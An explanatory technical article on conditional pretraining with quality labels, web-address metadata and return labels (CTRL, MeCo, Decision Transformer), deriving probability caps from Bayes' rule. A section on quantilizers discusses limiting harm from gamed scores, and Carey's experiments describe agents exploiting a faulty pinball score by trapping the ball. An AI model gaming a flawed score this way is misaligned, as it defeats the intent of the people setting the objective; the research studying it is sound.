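# Conditional pretraining with quality labels and control tokens

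## How a quality label changes what a model produces

Conditional pretraining trains a language model on text labeled with its quality, outcome or source. The label can be a word such as "good", a grade, a numerical score or the address of the website the text came from. A user who later wants text of a particular kind puts its label in front of the request. Standard pretraining uses the same text without the labels. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work dating back to 2017 and lists uses ranging from robot control to reducing toxic language. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from NVIDIA, applies the method to models of 7.5 and 12 billion parameters.

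Most of what a label can and cannot do follows from one line of probability theory. It needs a little preparation.

### The output distribution and its tail

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole output x, written p(x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Pretraining adjusts the model to give the highest possible probability to the token that actually comes next, across an enormous corpus of text. A model that did this perfectly would produce each kind of text as often as it appears in the corpus.

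A model's base distribution is the set of outputs it gives when nobody supplies a label, together with their probabilities. If a model is asked ten thousand times for the same short program or proof, most of the answers will be middling, some will be wrong, and perhaps one will be excellent. The model can produce excellent answers, but they lie in the tail of the distribution, where probabilities are low. Standard pretraining doesn't favor the tail, because its objective rewards matching the whole corpus, including the mediocre text in its full proportion.

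### Attaching a label and supplying it

A procedure called the scorer decides which text gets the label. It may be a classifier, a second language model acting as judge, a test suite, a game score or a human reader. Korbak and colleagues used three automatic scorers: a classifier for toxic comments, a detector of personal information, and a program that checks Python code against a style guide. They split each document into sentences or lines, scored each piece, and marked it with a control token, which was "good" if the score reached a threshold and "bad" otherwise. They left about 1% of the pieces unmarked so that the model would also see text without control tokens. To generate text, they started the model off with the "good" token and blocked it from writing the "bad" one.

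Cui and colleagues use a judge model to read each document once before training and grade it on five qualities, including expertise and factual accuracy. These grades determine an overall grade on a five-step scale from low to high. The overall grade goes in front of the document as ordinary words, so the model's vocabulary doesn't change.

In both cases the label stands before the text, and it has to. A model predicts each token from what precedes it, so a label at the end of a document could not influence the writing. The training objective stays the usual one. For a label c followed by a text x, the quantity that training pushes up splits in two:

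log p(c, x) = log p(c) + log p(x|c)

The log p(c) term teaches the model how common the label is, and log p(x|c), where the bar means "given", teaches it how text with that label differs from other text. Because the corpus still contains all the text, the model also keeps its ordinary behaviour. When Cui and colleagues left the quality grade out at test time, their model scored about the same as one trained without grades.

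### The identity, and the cap that follows from it

Let p(c|x) be the chance that the scorer marks output x. For a fixed rule such as "passes all the tests" it is either 0 or 1. Let p(c) be the label share, the fraction of the base distribution that carries the label. The probability that an output both is x and carries the label can be written in two ways, as p(x) times p(c|x) or as p(c) times p(x|c). Setting them equal and dividing by p(c) gives Bayes' rule:

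p(x|c) = p(x) · p(c|x) / p(c)

Generating with the label therefore means taking the base distribution and multiplying each output's probability by p(c|x)/p(c). Since p(c|x) is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the multiplier cannot exceed 1/p(c):

p(x|c) ≤ p(x) / p(c)

If a model has learned p(x|c) exactly, conditioning on a label multiplies the probability of any output by at most the inverse of the label's share of the data. A label on the top 10% of outputs allows a factor of at most 10, or about 3.3 bits, where each bit is one doubling. A label on the top 0.1% allows a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the top step of a five-step grade covered a fifth of all documents, it would allow a factor of 5. An output that the base distribution never contains has zero probability under any label.

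The identity also describes models tuned to human preferences. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) treats an aligned model as the base model conditioned on a positive label. It proves that, among large enough samples from the aligned model, those with higher average reward have lower average log-probability under the base model.

The actual effect of a label can be far smaller than the cap of 1/p(c). Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives an example with two slot-machine arms that pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505. A player who picks at random succeeds half the time, so the label "success" covers half the record and the cap is 2. Yet conditioning on success only raises the chance of choosing the better arm from 50% to 50.5%, and the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505. The effect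 is small because both arms succeed about equally often, so knowing that a pull succeeded gives almost no information about which arm it was. Russo proves that the relative gain in such a one-step choice equals the squared coefficient of variation of the success rates (their standard deviation divided by their mean, squared), which is 0.0001 here.

The same caution applies to each request. Given a prompt, every term of the identity is conditional on that prompt, so the cap is the inverse of the label's share among the prompt's continuations. Suppose a judge gives its top mark to 10% of a web corpus but to 60% of the programming text in it. The label can then raise a text's probability by at most a factor of 10 across the corpus, but by less than 1.7 on a programming request. Much of the label's effect across the corpus is to favor programming over other text.

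### A worked example with an imperfect scorer

Conditioning on a quality label can make excellent outputs much more common while most outputs remain ordinary. Suppose 1 in 10,000 documents is excellent, and a scorer labels 90% of the excellent documents but also 0.5% of the ordinary ones by mistake. In a corpus of 10 million documents, it labels 900 of the 1,000 excellent documents and 49,995 of the 9,999,000 ordinary ones. A model conditioned on the label reproduces this mixture, so about 1.8% of its outputs are excellent, which is 177 times the base rate.

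For an even chance of an excellent output, the label can be wrongly applied to at most 900 documents, the same number it is correctly applied to. That is an error rate of about 0.009% among the almost 10 million documents that are not excellent. About 1,800 of the 10 million documents then carry the label.

| Ordinary documents marked by mistake | Labelled documents in 10 million | Excellent share when the label is supplied | Gain over the base rate |
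|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 9 times |
| 0.5% | about 50,900 | 1.8% | 177 times |
| 0.05% | about 5,900 | 15% | about 1,530 times |
| 0.009% | about 1,800 | 50% | 5,000 times |

All four rows assume a scorer that catches 90% of the excellent documents. Catching all of them would raise the 1.8% only to 2.0%, whereas halving the number of documents marked by mistake would raise it to 3.5%. The share of excellent outputs under the label equals the label's precision, the fraction of marked documents that deserve the mark. The gain is the fraction of excellent documents caught divided by the label share, so a strong label must mark few documents and be right about them. Even a scorer that judges 99.5% of ordinary documents correctly is mediocre for this purpose.

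A rare label can even do harm if it is imprecise. Russo sets up a hundred slot-machine arms, of which one reliably pays about 0.9 and the other ninety-nine average 0.5 but vary between nearly 0 and nearly 1. If a pull counts as a success when it pays more than 0.8, the reliable arm succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 30%, so the label favors the better arm. With the threshold at 0.99, the figures are about 1.5% and 6%, so the label is far rarer and mostly marks luck. In Russo's calculation, a fairly high threshold does better than the unthresholded reward, but past a certain point the gain becomes negative.

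Quality labels also require computation that their users never see. To find the 1,800 documents, a scorer had to go through all 10 million. A person who types one short prefix and gets an excellent answer half the time is relying on that search, which somebody else ran before training. Cui and colleagues include the scoring in their compute totals, counting two arithmetic operations per judge parameter for every token the judge processes and six per model parameter for every training token. Because the search covered only the corpus, the model has to generalise from what it found to answer a new request.

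### Filtering, and taking the best of several samples

Filtering means training only on the data above a quality threshold. In theory, it has the same target as conditioning. Russo defines the success-conditioned policy by Bayes' rule and shows that it also minimises the ordinary next-token loss on successful examples alone, which are exactly what a filtered corpus contains.

Filtering and conditional pretraining differ in how much text the model learns from. In the last row of the table, filtering leaves 1,800 documents, far too few to teach an untrained model to write. Conditional pretraining keeps all 10 million, so the model can learn grammar, facts and programming from the ordinary documents while the label indicates which manner to adopt. Korbak and colleagues keep bad text in the corpus so that the model can learn from it without imitating it when generating. Their version of filtering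 drops every document whose average score falls below the threshold and repeats the remaining ones until the training budget is used up. A conditioned model also retains its base distribution, and its "bad" label works as well as its "good" one, which a developer may or may not want.

In best-of-n sampling, the user draws n outputs from the unlabelled model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution this produces. Let F(x) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws is x when none of them beats x and at least one equals it, so its probability is F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ. If no two outputs tie, F(x) − F⁻(x) is p(x), the chance of getting x in a single draw, and the new probability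 is at most n times p(x). Best of ten and a perfect top-tenth label therefore have the same tenfold cap, and both can raise a one-in-ten-thousand output to about one in a thousand.

A model given an exact top-tenth label always produces something from the top tenth. The best of ten draws from the base model lands there 65% of the time, since all ten can miss, but it departs less from the base model. The standard measure of this departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the factor by which the probabilities have changed. Beirami and colleagues prove that for best-of-n it is at most log(n) − (n−1)/n, a formula earlier papers had treated as exact. For n = 10 this bound is 2.0 bits, compared with a divergence of 3.3 bits for the label.

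In the worked example, a user of the unlabelled model who has a perfect scorer needs about 178 samples to match the label's 1.8% chance of at least one excellent output, and about 6,900 for a 50% chance. Combining the two methods, by drawing many samples with the label, cuts the 6,900 to about 39. The scorer that picks among those 39 must be better than the one that made the labels, because the labelling scorer would rate all 39 excellent.

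### Labels as quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a chooser of this kind for safety reasons. A system that picks whatever action maximises a score will find any flaws in the score. Taylor's 2016 paper "Quantilizers" instead describes a chooser that ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might hold the actions a human would take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

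If a label marks exactly the best fraction q of a model's outputs, then p(c) = q, and p(c|x) is 1 for the marked outputs and 0 for the others. Conditioning on the label therefore gives each marked output probability p(x)/q and every other output probability zero, which makes the conditioned model a quantilizer. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) formally states the defining property of a quantilizer, which is the same cap as before. A quantilizer chooses no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

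Taylor's guarantee limits the average harm from a model's outputs, where each output's harm is zero or more and hidden from the scorer. If no output's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, average harm cannot rise by more than that factor either. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much. The argument only requires p(c|x) to be at most 1, so it also covers noisy labels. According to MIRI, the exact quantilizer is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

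The same cap applies to good and bad outputs, so loosening it for one loosens it for the other. Suppose one base output in a million contains something seriously harmful that the scorer rates as excellent. A top-10% label can raise that rate to at most one in 100,000. The label that yields excellent outputs half the time applies to only 1,800 in 10 million outputs, so it can raise the rate to as much as one in 180.

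Russo shows that conditioning is still cautious compared with many reinforcement-learning methods, which limit how far a model may move by capping a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under a fixed cap, an action with base probability δ can reach a probability on the order of 1/log(1/δ). Conditioning solves a similar problem with a cap on the chi-squared divergence instead, which lets the action reach only the order of √δ. For a one-in-a-million action, these limits are roughly 7% and 0.1%, ignoring constants.

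The guarantee requires a tolerable base distribution, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, where the factors compound. Something similar happens when every line of a document has its own label, as in the experiments of Korbak and colleagues. If half of all lines earned the "good" token, independently of one another, ten good lines in a row would have a label share of one in 1,024, and the cap for the whole passage would be 1,024 instead of 2. The higher cap may be part of why they found that labels on sentences and lines worked much better than labels on whole documents, but it also loosens the limit on harm by the same amount.

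Carey adds that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the score overrates outputs because the qualities it leaves out are mostly bad. When it leaves out good qualities, either plain imitation or outright maximising gives a better guarantee.

### What a trained network does with the label

All of this assumes exact conditioning, which a trained network only approximates. Carey's experiments show the gap in three simulated control tasks with deliberately faulty scores, including a pinball game in which a player can pile up points by trapping the ball between the bumpers. Carey trained quantilizers by imitating only the top-scoring demonstrations. In all three tasks, they did better than agents that maximised the faulty score. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, they did clearly better in one task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball,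 the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that the network is trained on a limited number of samples, without access to the base distribution.

Russo shows that if the network's loss, summed over a whole output, exceeds that of the ideal conditioned model by Δ, their success rates differ by at most √(Δ/2) in settings like text generation, where only the choice of tokens is random. This bound is small only when Δ is very small. An excess of 0.02 over a thousand-token answer, or 0.00002 per token, still allows a difference of 10 percentage points.

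The approximation errs in both directions because one set of parameters serves all the labels. If only 1,800 documents carry the top label, the network has to fill in the rest from what it learned elsewhere. It may blur the label, so that some of its output under the label is ordinary text. It may associate the label with the most easily detected features of the marked documents, such as their length, formatting or subject. Or it may extrapolate from the difference between poor and good text and produce something better, or stranger, than any document that carried the label. In that case, neither the cap of 1/p(c) nor the guarantee about harm holds. Experiments have to determine how much labelled data a network needs before it conditions reliably.

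A model needs additional training to learn a quality label. When Korbak and colleagues added their two control tokens to a model after standard pretraining, its capabilities and its compliance with the stated preferences both dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of further training.

Some methods deliberately exceed the cap on how much a label can raise an output's probability. Guidance, a sampling technique common in image generators, exaggerates the difference that a label makes. In a relabelling round, the developer samples from the model, labels the samples and trains the model on them again. This replaces the base distribution, so the caps from successive rounds multiply.

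## Web addresses as labels: CTRL and metadata conditioning

A web address is an easy label to assign, because the crawler records it when collecting the page and no scorer has to read the text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce Research built a language model around labels of this sort. It has 1.63 billion parameters, and they described it as the largest publicly released language model at the time. They trained it on 140 GB of text, with a control code in front of every stretch.

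### Source codes in CTRL

Most of the codes name a source. "Wikipedia" marks English Wikipedia, "Books" marks Project Gutenberg, and "Reviews" marks Amazon product reviews. Text from 45 Reddit forums carries codes such as "Legal" for a legal-advice forum and "Horror" for a forum of scary stories. A second code can follow some of the codes, such as a star rating from 1 to 5 after "Reviews" or the full address of a page after "Links".

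Keskar and colleagues cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source code at the start of each, so the code was always within the model's reach. The loss for a sequence x with code c is

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, c)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the text. This is the log p(x|c) term from the previous section without the log p(c) term, so the model learns nothing about how common each source is. Ratings and page addresses sit inside the text like ordinary words, so the model learns to predict those as well.

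In the paper's samples, the same prompt produces different text under different control codes. After "A knife", the "Horror" code produces text about a scream and a spider, and the "Reviews" code produces text about a satisfied customer. Web addresses also work as codes, even invented ones. Given three such CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the years 2007, 2014 and 2018, the model wrote about Bush, Obama and Trump.

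Keskar and colleagues hand-picked these examples and did not report how often a code has the intended effect. They also recommend near-greedy sampling, which takes the most probable next token and penalises repetition, so their output shows the most typical text under a code but not how much the text varies.

The samples show that the codes don't ensure factual accuracy. The "Wikipedia" sample on anarchism has an encyclopedia's tone but credits Pierre-Joseph Proudhon with *The Poverty of Philosophy*, a book Karl Marx wrote against him. In the story for September 2007, Bush meets Tony Blair, who had left office nearly three months earlier. The star rating isn't a quality label for the text, because it grades the product. A rating of 1 gives an angry review and a rating of 5 a happy one, but either can be well or badly written.

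Because the model computes p(x|c) for every source, a user can also run it backwards and ask which source a passage most resembles. The user supplies the same passage under each code, compares the probabilities, and applies Bayes' rule:

p(c|x) ∝ p(x|c) · p(c)

Keskar and colleagues set the prior p(c) equal for all sources, because using each source's true share of the corpus favored the largest sources too heavily. The method attributes two lines of Shakespeare to Project Gutenberg and a sentence against carbohydrates to forums about fitness and dieting. Even removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." drops a conspiracy forum from the top three sources. A science forum is in the top three both for that sentence and for its opposite, since people argue about a claim in the same places where they assert it. Keskar and colleagues warn against reading the attributions as a measure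 of truth.

### Why the source lowers prediction loss

A model predicts better when its input includes a source label, because it no longer has to average over sources. Suppose a corpus is half Wikipedia and half Reddit, and 10% of Reddit posts begin with the word "I" but only 0.2% of Wikipedia articles do. Without a label, the best probability for "I" as the first word is the average, 5.1%. With the Reddit label in front, it is 10%. On a post that begins with "I", the label reduces the loss by log₂(10/5.1), or 0.97 bits.

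After that first word, the label adds almost no information. A post that starts with "I" is from Reddit with 98% probability, so the unlabelled model can adjust its later predictions nearly as well as the labelled one. When the opening is more neutral, the saving is spread over more words. Either way, a label reduces the loss on a whole document by at most log(1/p(c)), the cap from the previous section. For two equally common sources, that is one bit, however long the document is.

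A saving this small cannot by itself make a model much better, so any larger benefit has to come from how the network learns. During training, every document adjusts the same parameters. Web pages about Apple's chief executive range from biographies to the joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore", and without labels, both kinds of page correct the model's predictions for the same words. A label could plausibly let the network separate these corrections, so that a joke changes its predictions about jokes more than its predictions about facts, but nobody has confirmed this explanation.

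### Metadata conditioning and the cooldown

The Tim Cook example comes from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton University paper that tested whether source labels make ordinary pretraining more efficient. Its method, MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown), has two stages. For the first 90% of training, a line naming its website, such as en.wikipedia.org, precedes each document. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on documents without labels. The learning-rate schedule and optimizer state carry over between stages. The loss covers only the document, because including the label tokens gave slightly worse results in preliminary experiments.

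Training ends with a cooldown on unlabelled documents because most users will never type a web address. Gao and colleagues trained one model with addresses on every document and then tested it without them. It averaged 50.3% on ten question-answering benchmarks, against 55.7% for standard pretraining. On one commonsense test it scored 37.2%, against 64.8%. Leaving the address off 10% of documents, scattered throughout training, raised the average to 56.4%. Putting the same 10% at the end as a cooldown gave 56.7%. A cooldown of 20% did about as well, and one of 30% did worse.

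The central comparison uses 1.6-billion-parameter models trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM, a web corpus that had already been filtered for quality. Each test question came with five solved examples and no web address. MeCo scored 56.7%, one point above standard pretraining. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the paper reports that MeCo needs 33% less data. This reduction is large relative to the one-point gain because scores rise slowly at this stage, and standard pretraining needs another 80 billion tokens to gain that point.

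MeCo's average gain was 0.2 points for a model of 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for models of 3 billion and 8 billion, though the largest trained on only 80 billion tokens. MeCo also helped on two less filtered corpora, by 1.1 and 0.8 points. Results varied widely across the ten tests. The 1.6-billion model gained 5.2 points on one and lost ground on three. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of a standard run on three different sets of data, and the average score varied by about 0.1 points. That check leaves out any variation from the first 90% of training.

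The finished MeCo model had no lower prediction loss than the standard one. Its perplexity, a measure of loss in which lower is better, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for standard pretraining. Given the bound above, any improvement in loss should be small. Wikipedia is the most common site in DCLM, with 0.256% of documents, so its name can save at most 8.6 bits per article. At a perplexity of 13.2, a token takes about 3.7 bits to encode and a 1,000-token article takes about 3,700, so the label can save roughly 0.2%.

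### What the label has to contain

Gao and colleagues then changed the label to find out which part of it mattered, always testing the finished model without labels.

| Label in front of each training document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (standard pretraining) | 55.7 |
| Name of the website | 56.7 |
| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
| Ending of the site's name only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
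| Site name for the most frequent 0.2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.4 |
| A random string, always the same one for the same site | 56.7 |
| A short topic written by a language model | 56.6 |

Random strings worked exactly as well as real names, even though they only indicate which documents belong together. So the benefit for unlabelled tests does not depend on the model associating "wikipedia" with reliability. Gao and colleagues conclude that the label works by grouping documents. They hypothesise that grouping helps either because the model learns to give more weight to useful groups, or because it builds a better-organised representation of the corpus without learning which groups are good. They say they have no mechanistic explanation.

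Keeping only the names of the biggest sites, which account for about 42% of the text, lost some of the gain, so the names of rare sites also help. Topic labels worked as well as site names but took about 1,500 GPU-hours to generate, roughly as many as training the model.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared three kinds of label, which were full page addresses, a classifier's quality scores, and topic and format labels (576 combinations). They left 10% of the documents unlabelled and mixed these evenly through training instead of saving them for the end. Only the addresses sped up training. The model trained with them matched the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens, 40% fewer than the standard model used.

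That saving appeared only when the test prompt included five solved examples. With no examples, the address-trained model scored 46.9% and the standard one 46.7%, which is no real difference. The benefit is therefore fragile, at least for models of this size. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce MeCo's gain: their version with a cooldown scored 46.7%, the same as standard pretraining. They suggest the different corpus, model and testing software as possible reasons. Both groups found that addresses help, but they disagree on whether a final unlabelled stage does.

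### Finer labels, labels after the text, and learned labels

The quality and topic labels in that comparison may have failed because they were too coarse. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) tested finer labels in the same set-up. It replaced the whole-number quality score, which took only three values in the corpus, with the classifier's raw score in steps of a tenth. It also replaced the 576 topic and format combinations with open-ended descriptions written by a language model. The coarse labels had not improved the five-example average over standard pretraining (46.7%), but both finer labels raised it to 47.3%, while page addresses reached 47.7%. The model trained with the finer quality score matched the standard model after 60 billion tokens, as early as the one trained with addresses.

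Fine granularity, which Fan and colleagues consider the key, does not seem to be the full explanation. A score in steps of a tenth has at most a few dozen values here, so it carries about five bits, while the 576 combinations that gave no benefit can carry up to nine. The evidence for the ranking is also weaker than it looks in the results table, because they averaged three runs for each method that beat the standard model and the differences are around half a point. A model with both addresses and fine quality scores, which each helped alone, learned faster at first but finished about level with standard pretraining.

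Fan and colleagues also tested the parts of the page address separately. The site name alone gave 47.2%, the path after it 46.9%, and the opening "https://" 46.6%, although most of the model's attention went to that opening. Addresses were the only label that clearly lowered training loss, which they attribute partly to copying. A page's path often summarises its content, so the model can copy words from the label when predicting the text. A drop in loss from copying is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

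A label can also go after the text. The joint probability then splits the other way:

log p(x, c) = log p(x) + log p(c|x)

The first term is standard pretraining, and the second trains the model to predict the label from the document. A label placed after the document can't steer generation, but learning to predict it may push the model to represent what the document is about. Open-ended topic descriptions worked best, with 47.3%, compared with 47.1% for coarse quality scores. The best of these models needed about 20% fewer tokens than the standard one, a smaller reduction than a label before the document can give.

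Even labels with no content can improve a model. Fan and colleagues added five new tokens and put the same five in front of 90% of all sequences, regardless of the text. Such a label carries no information about the document, because p(c|x) equals p(c) and the multiplier in Bayes' rule is exactly 1. The model still scored 47.1%, a gain of 0.4 points, while a pair of empty markers gave no gain. On synthetic documents of low, medium and high quality, the model's attention to the five tokens differed by quality, so it may use them to store an estimate of what kind of text it is processing. Some of the benefit of source labels may therefore come from this extra storage rather than from information about the source.

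Developers have also trained much larger models with metadata. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token, that was trained on more than 17 trillion tokens with metadata attached as "meta tokens". The company included these tokens in the loss at first, then excluded them partway through pretraining. For a label that precedes its text, this drops the log p(c) term, so the model stops learning to predict the label but still learns to use it when predicting the text. A single training run cannot show how much the metadata contributed, and the losses before and after the change aren't directly comparable because they average over different tokens.

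### Learning speed, unlabelled output and labelled output

A claim that labels "improve" a model can mean that it learns faster, that its output is better when no label is given, or that its output is better when one is given. The EPFL study comparing web addresses with topic and format labels measured all three on the same models.

| Five-example tests, average of nine | Page address | Topic and format label |
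|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed to match 100 billion of standard pretraining | 60 billion | no saving |
| Score without the label (standard pretraining: 46.7) | 47.8 | 46.7 |
| Score with a suitable label | 48.3 | 47.5 |

A model that learns faster needs fewer tokens to reach a given level, so a developer can get the same gain by training a standard model on more data. Gao and colleagues' standard model caught up with MeCo once it had trained on 240 billion tokens. Faster learning doesn't guarantee that a model works well when people leave the label out. For example, the model trained without a cooldown collapsed in that case. Whether unlabelled output improves depends on how much unlabelled text the model was trained on, and when.

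Including the label in the prompt also improves output, a separate gain that more ordinary training doesn't provide. When Gao and colleagues put a suitable web address before every test question, the standard model's score rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%, while MeCo's rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. Topic and format labels are the clearest case, because they didn't change learning speed or unlabelled scores but raised scores by 0.8 points when the user supplied them. Fan and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade continuations of health and history prompts. They conclude that topic and format labels give effective control in a form people can read.

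All of these scores come from benchmarks for question answering and similar tasks. Neither group measured how often a model writes something excellent, with or without a web address.

### What a web address selects

Conditioning on an address selects for the publisher, and with it the publisher's topics, style and editing. Gao and colleagues tested MeCo on commonsense questions with no solved examples. It scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. They also drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with a toxicity classifier. Starting from Wikipedia's address instead of from nothing reduced MeCo's toxicity several-fold, and reduced the standard model's by less.

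Some of the most useful addresses are invented. Gao and colleagues got the gain from 56.7% to 57.2% by making up a site for each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com, without trying several and keeping the best. An invented site has a label share of zero, so Bayes' rule gives no answer for it. The model has to generalise from the parts of the name, and "fact" and "quiz" are evidently enough. Random strings taught the model as much as real names did, but this is the one use for which they would fail, because a user cannot invent a new random string that means "trivia".

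A label may improve answers on a trivia test by matching the form of the questions rather than by selecting for quality. Fact Monster's pages, like the questions, consist of short factual statements. The probing experiments in *Beyond URLs* also suggest that addresses convey more than quality. Fan and colleagues trained small classifiers to read properties of a document from the model's internal activations. The classifiers did better on models trained with addresses than on the standard model, both at identifying which of 13 *Guardian* journalists wrote an article and at recovering a document's quality score. The address carries information about both authorship and quality, and the training doesn't separate the two.

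How far a web address can raise the rate of excellent outputs depends on where the excellent documents are. As in the previous section, the gain is the fraction of excellent documents that carry the label, divided by the label's share of the corpus. Wikipedia makes up 0.256% of DCLM, so its address could multiply the rate by at most 390, and only if every excellent document in the corpus were a Wikipedia article. If Wikipedia held 1% of them, the gain would be about 4, and an output that occurs once in 10,000 tries would occur once in 2,600. Wikipedia's stubs and clumsy articles carry the same label, so the address also raises the rate of outputs like them. For a request such as a short program, the gain could be smaller still, because it depends on Wikipedia's share of the good programs.

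## Asking for a high score: Decision Transformer and design tasks

A score, unlike a web address, records how well an attempt went. Reinforcement learning produces many such scores. A program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and earns a numerical reward for some of its actions. The total reward over one attempt is called the return. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot practise and has to learn from a fixed record of earlier attempts, good and bad.

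In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-style network to continue recorded attempts labelled with their returns, then prompted it with a high return. Standard offline methods instead estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring and choose the action with the highest estimate. Jürgen Schmidhuber and others had proposed the same approach in 2019. They called it upside-down reinforcement learning because the return is an input to the model rather than a prediction. Chen and colleagues added the transformer, which can use a long history of earlier steps.

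### Returns as labels

At each step t, the record contains a state sₜ (what the agent observed), an action aₜ and a reward rₜ. Chen and colleagues replace the reward with the return-to-go, which is the reward still to come from that step until the end:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

An attempt that earns 0, then 1, then 2 points has returns-to-go of 3, 3 and 2. The model reads each attempt as the sequence R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂ and so on, and learns to predict each action from everything before it, up to a limit of 30 steps in most of the Atari games. The loss covers only the actions, so, like CTRL, the model learns how behaviour differs between labels but not how common each label is.

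To use the model, a person writes the desired return in the first position. The model picks an action, the environment gives a reward, and the software subtracts that reward from the desired return to get the label for the next step. If the desired return is 90 points and the first action earns 1, the next label is 89. Unlike a site name, which stays the same for a whole document, this label changes with every reward.

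Bayes' rule applies as before, with the return as the label and the recorded players' behaviour as the base distribution, so the cap of 1/p(c) still holds.

The model performed much worse without a history of earlier steps. When Chen and colleagues gave it only the current step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on the game Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and a professional gamer 100. They suggest that the history allows the model to identify which recorded player it is imitating. If so, the earlier steps partly serve the same purpose as a source label on text.

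### How much a return label gains

The clearest measurement comes from a small game called Key-to-Door. The agent passes through three rooms and earns a single reward at the door in the last room, but only if it picked up a key in the first. Chen and colleagues recorded players who moved at random, who succeed 3.1% of the time. A model trained on 10,000 of these attempts and asked for success achieved it 94.6% of the time. That is about 30 times the base rate, close to the maximum of 32 for a label that applies to 3.1% of the data. With 1,000 attempts, about 31 of which would have been successful, the success rate was 71.8%. The same network trained without the return label succeeded less than 2% of the time.

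Success in this game is only moderately rare, and the label marks it perfectly. Gains were more uneven in the larger tests, for which Chen and colleagues used D4RL, a collection of recorded attempts at controlling simulated robots. The figures below are averages over three walking and hopping robots, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. CQL (conservative Q-learning) was the strongest of the standard methods they compared.

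| Recorded attempts | Imitation without the label | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre player | 61.4 | 61.4 | 60.5 |
| Everything one player did while learning to be mediocre | 22.9 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
| The mediocre player's attempts plus an expert's | 58.7 | 100.8 | 90.7 |

The label added nothing when a single player of steady ability produced all the data, which fits Russo's result that conditioning on success gains little when success rates are similar. When the data mixed weak and strong play, the label raised the score by a large margin. Part of that gain may come from a weak baseline, because the baseline's 22.9 includes a score of 4.3 on one robot, where imitating the best 40% of the data gave 41.1.

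Chen and colleagues trained on four Atari games, using 1% of the steps recorded from an earlier game-playing agent. Adding the label roughly doubled the Breakout score, from 138.9 for plain imitation to 267.5, though the spread across three runs was almost 100 points. The Pong score rose from 85.2 to 106.1, and the Seaquest score barely changed. On Qbert, the labelled model scored 15.4, compared with 17.3 for plain imitation and 104.2 for CQL.

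Return labels also work when the reward arrives late, which matters for text because a judge usually grades a finished document. Chen and colleagues withheld all rewards from the hopping robot until the last step. Decision Transformer's score on the mixed expert dataset barely changed, from 107.6 to 107.3, while CQL's fell from 111.0 to 9.0.

### Copying only the best attempts

In theory, conditioning on a high return and training only on high-return attempts have the same target, so they should perform alike when data is plentiful. Chen and colleagues tested this by imitating only the best 10% of attempts in each dataset. Over eight of the D4RL datasets, this scored 56.7 on average, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer and 39.5 for imitating every attempt, so conditioning on return apparently had much the same effect as filtering the data.

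Filtering failed on Atari, where data was scarce. Imitating the best 10% of the data scored 28.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong, far below the labelled model's 267.5 and 106.1 and also below imitating all the data. A tenth of the 500,000 steps was too little to learn the games from. The percentage also can't be tuned in the offline setting, because the only way to find the best one is to play the game with each candidate model.

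*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum et al., 2022) repeated the comparison on 41 Atari games. Training on only the top 10% of attempts improved plain imitation but made the return-conditioned model worse. The return-conditioned model trained on all attempts beat both models trained on the top 10%. Weak play apparently contains useful information about how the games work.

### Requested and obtained returns

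Chen and colleagues also varied the requested return and plotted it against the return the model obtained. The two correlated strongly on every task and matched almost perfectly on Pong and two of the robots, so the same model could play badly, moderately or well on request. A filtered model offers less control because it has only one level of play.

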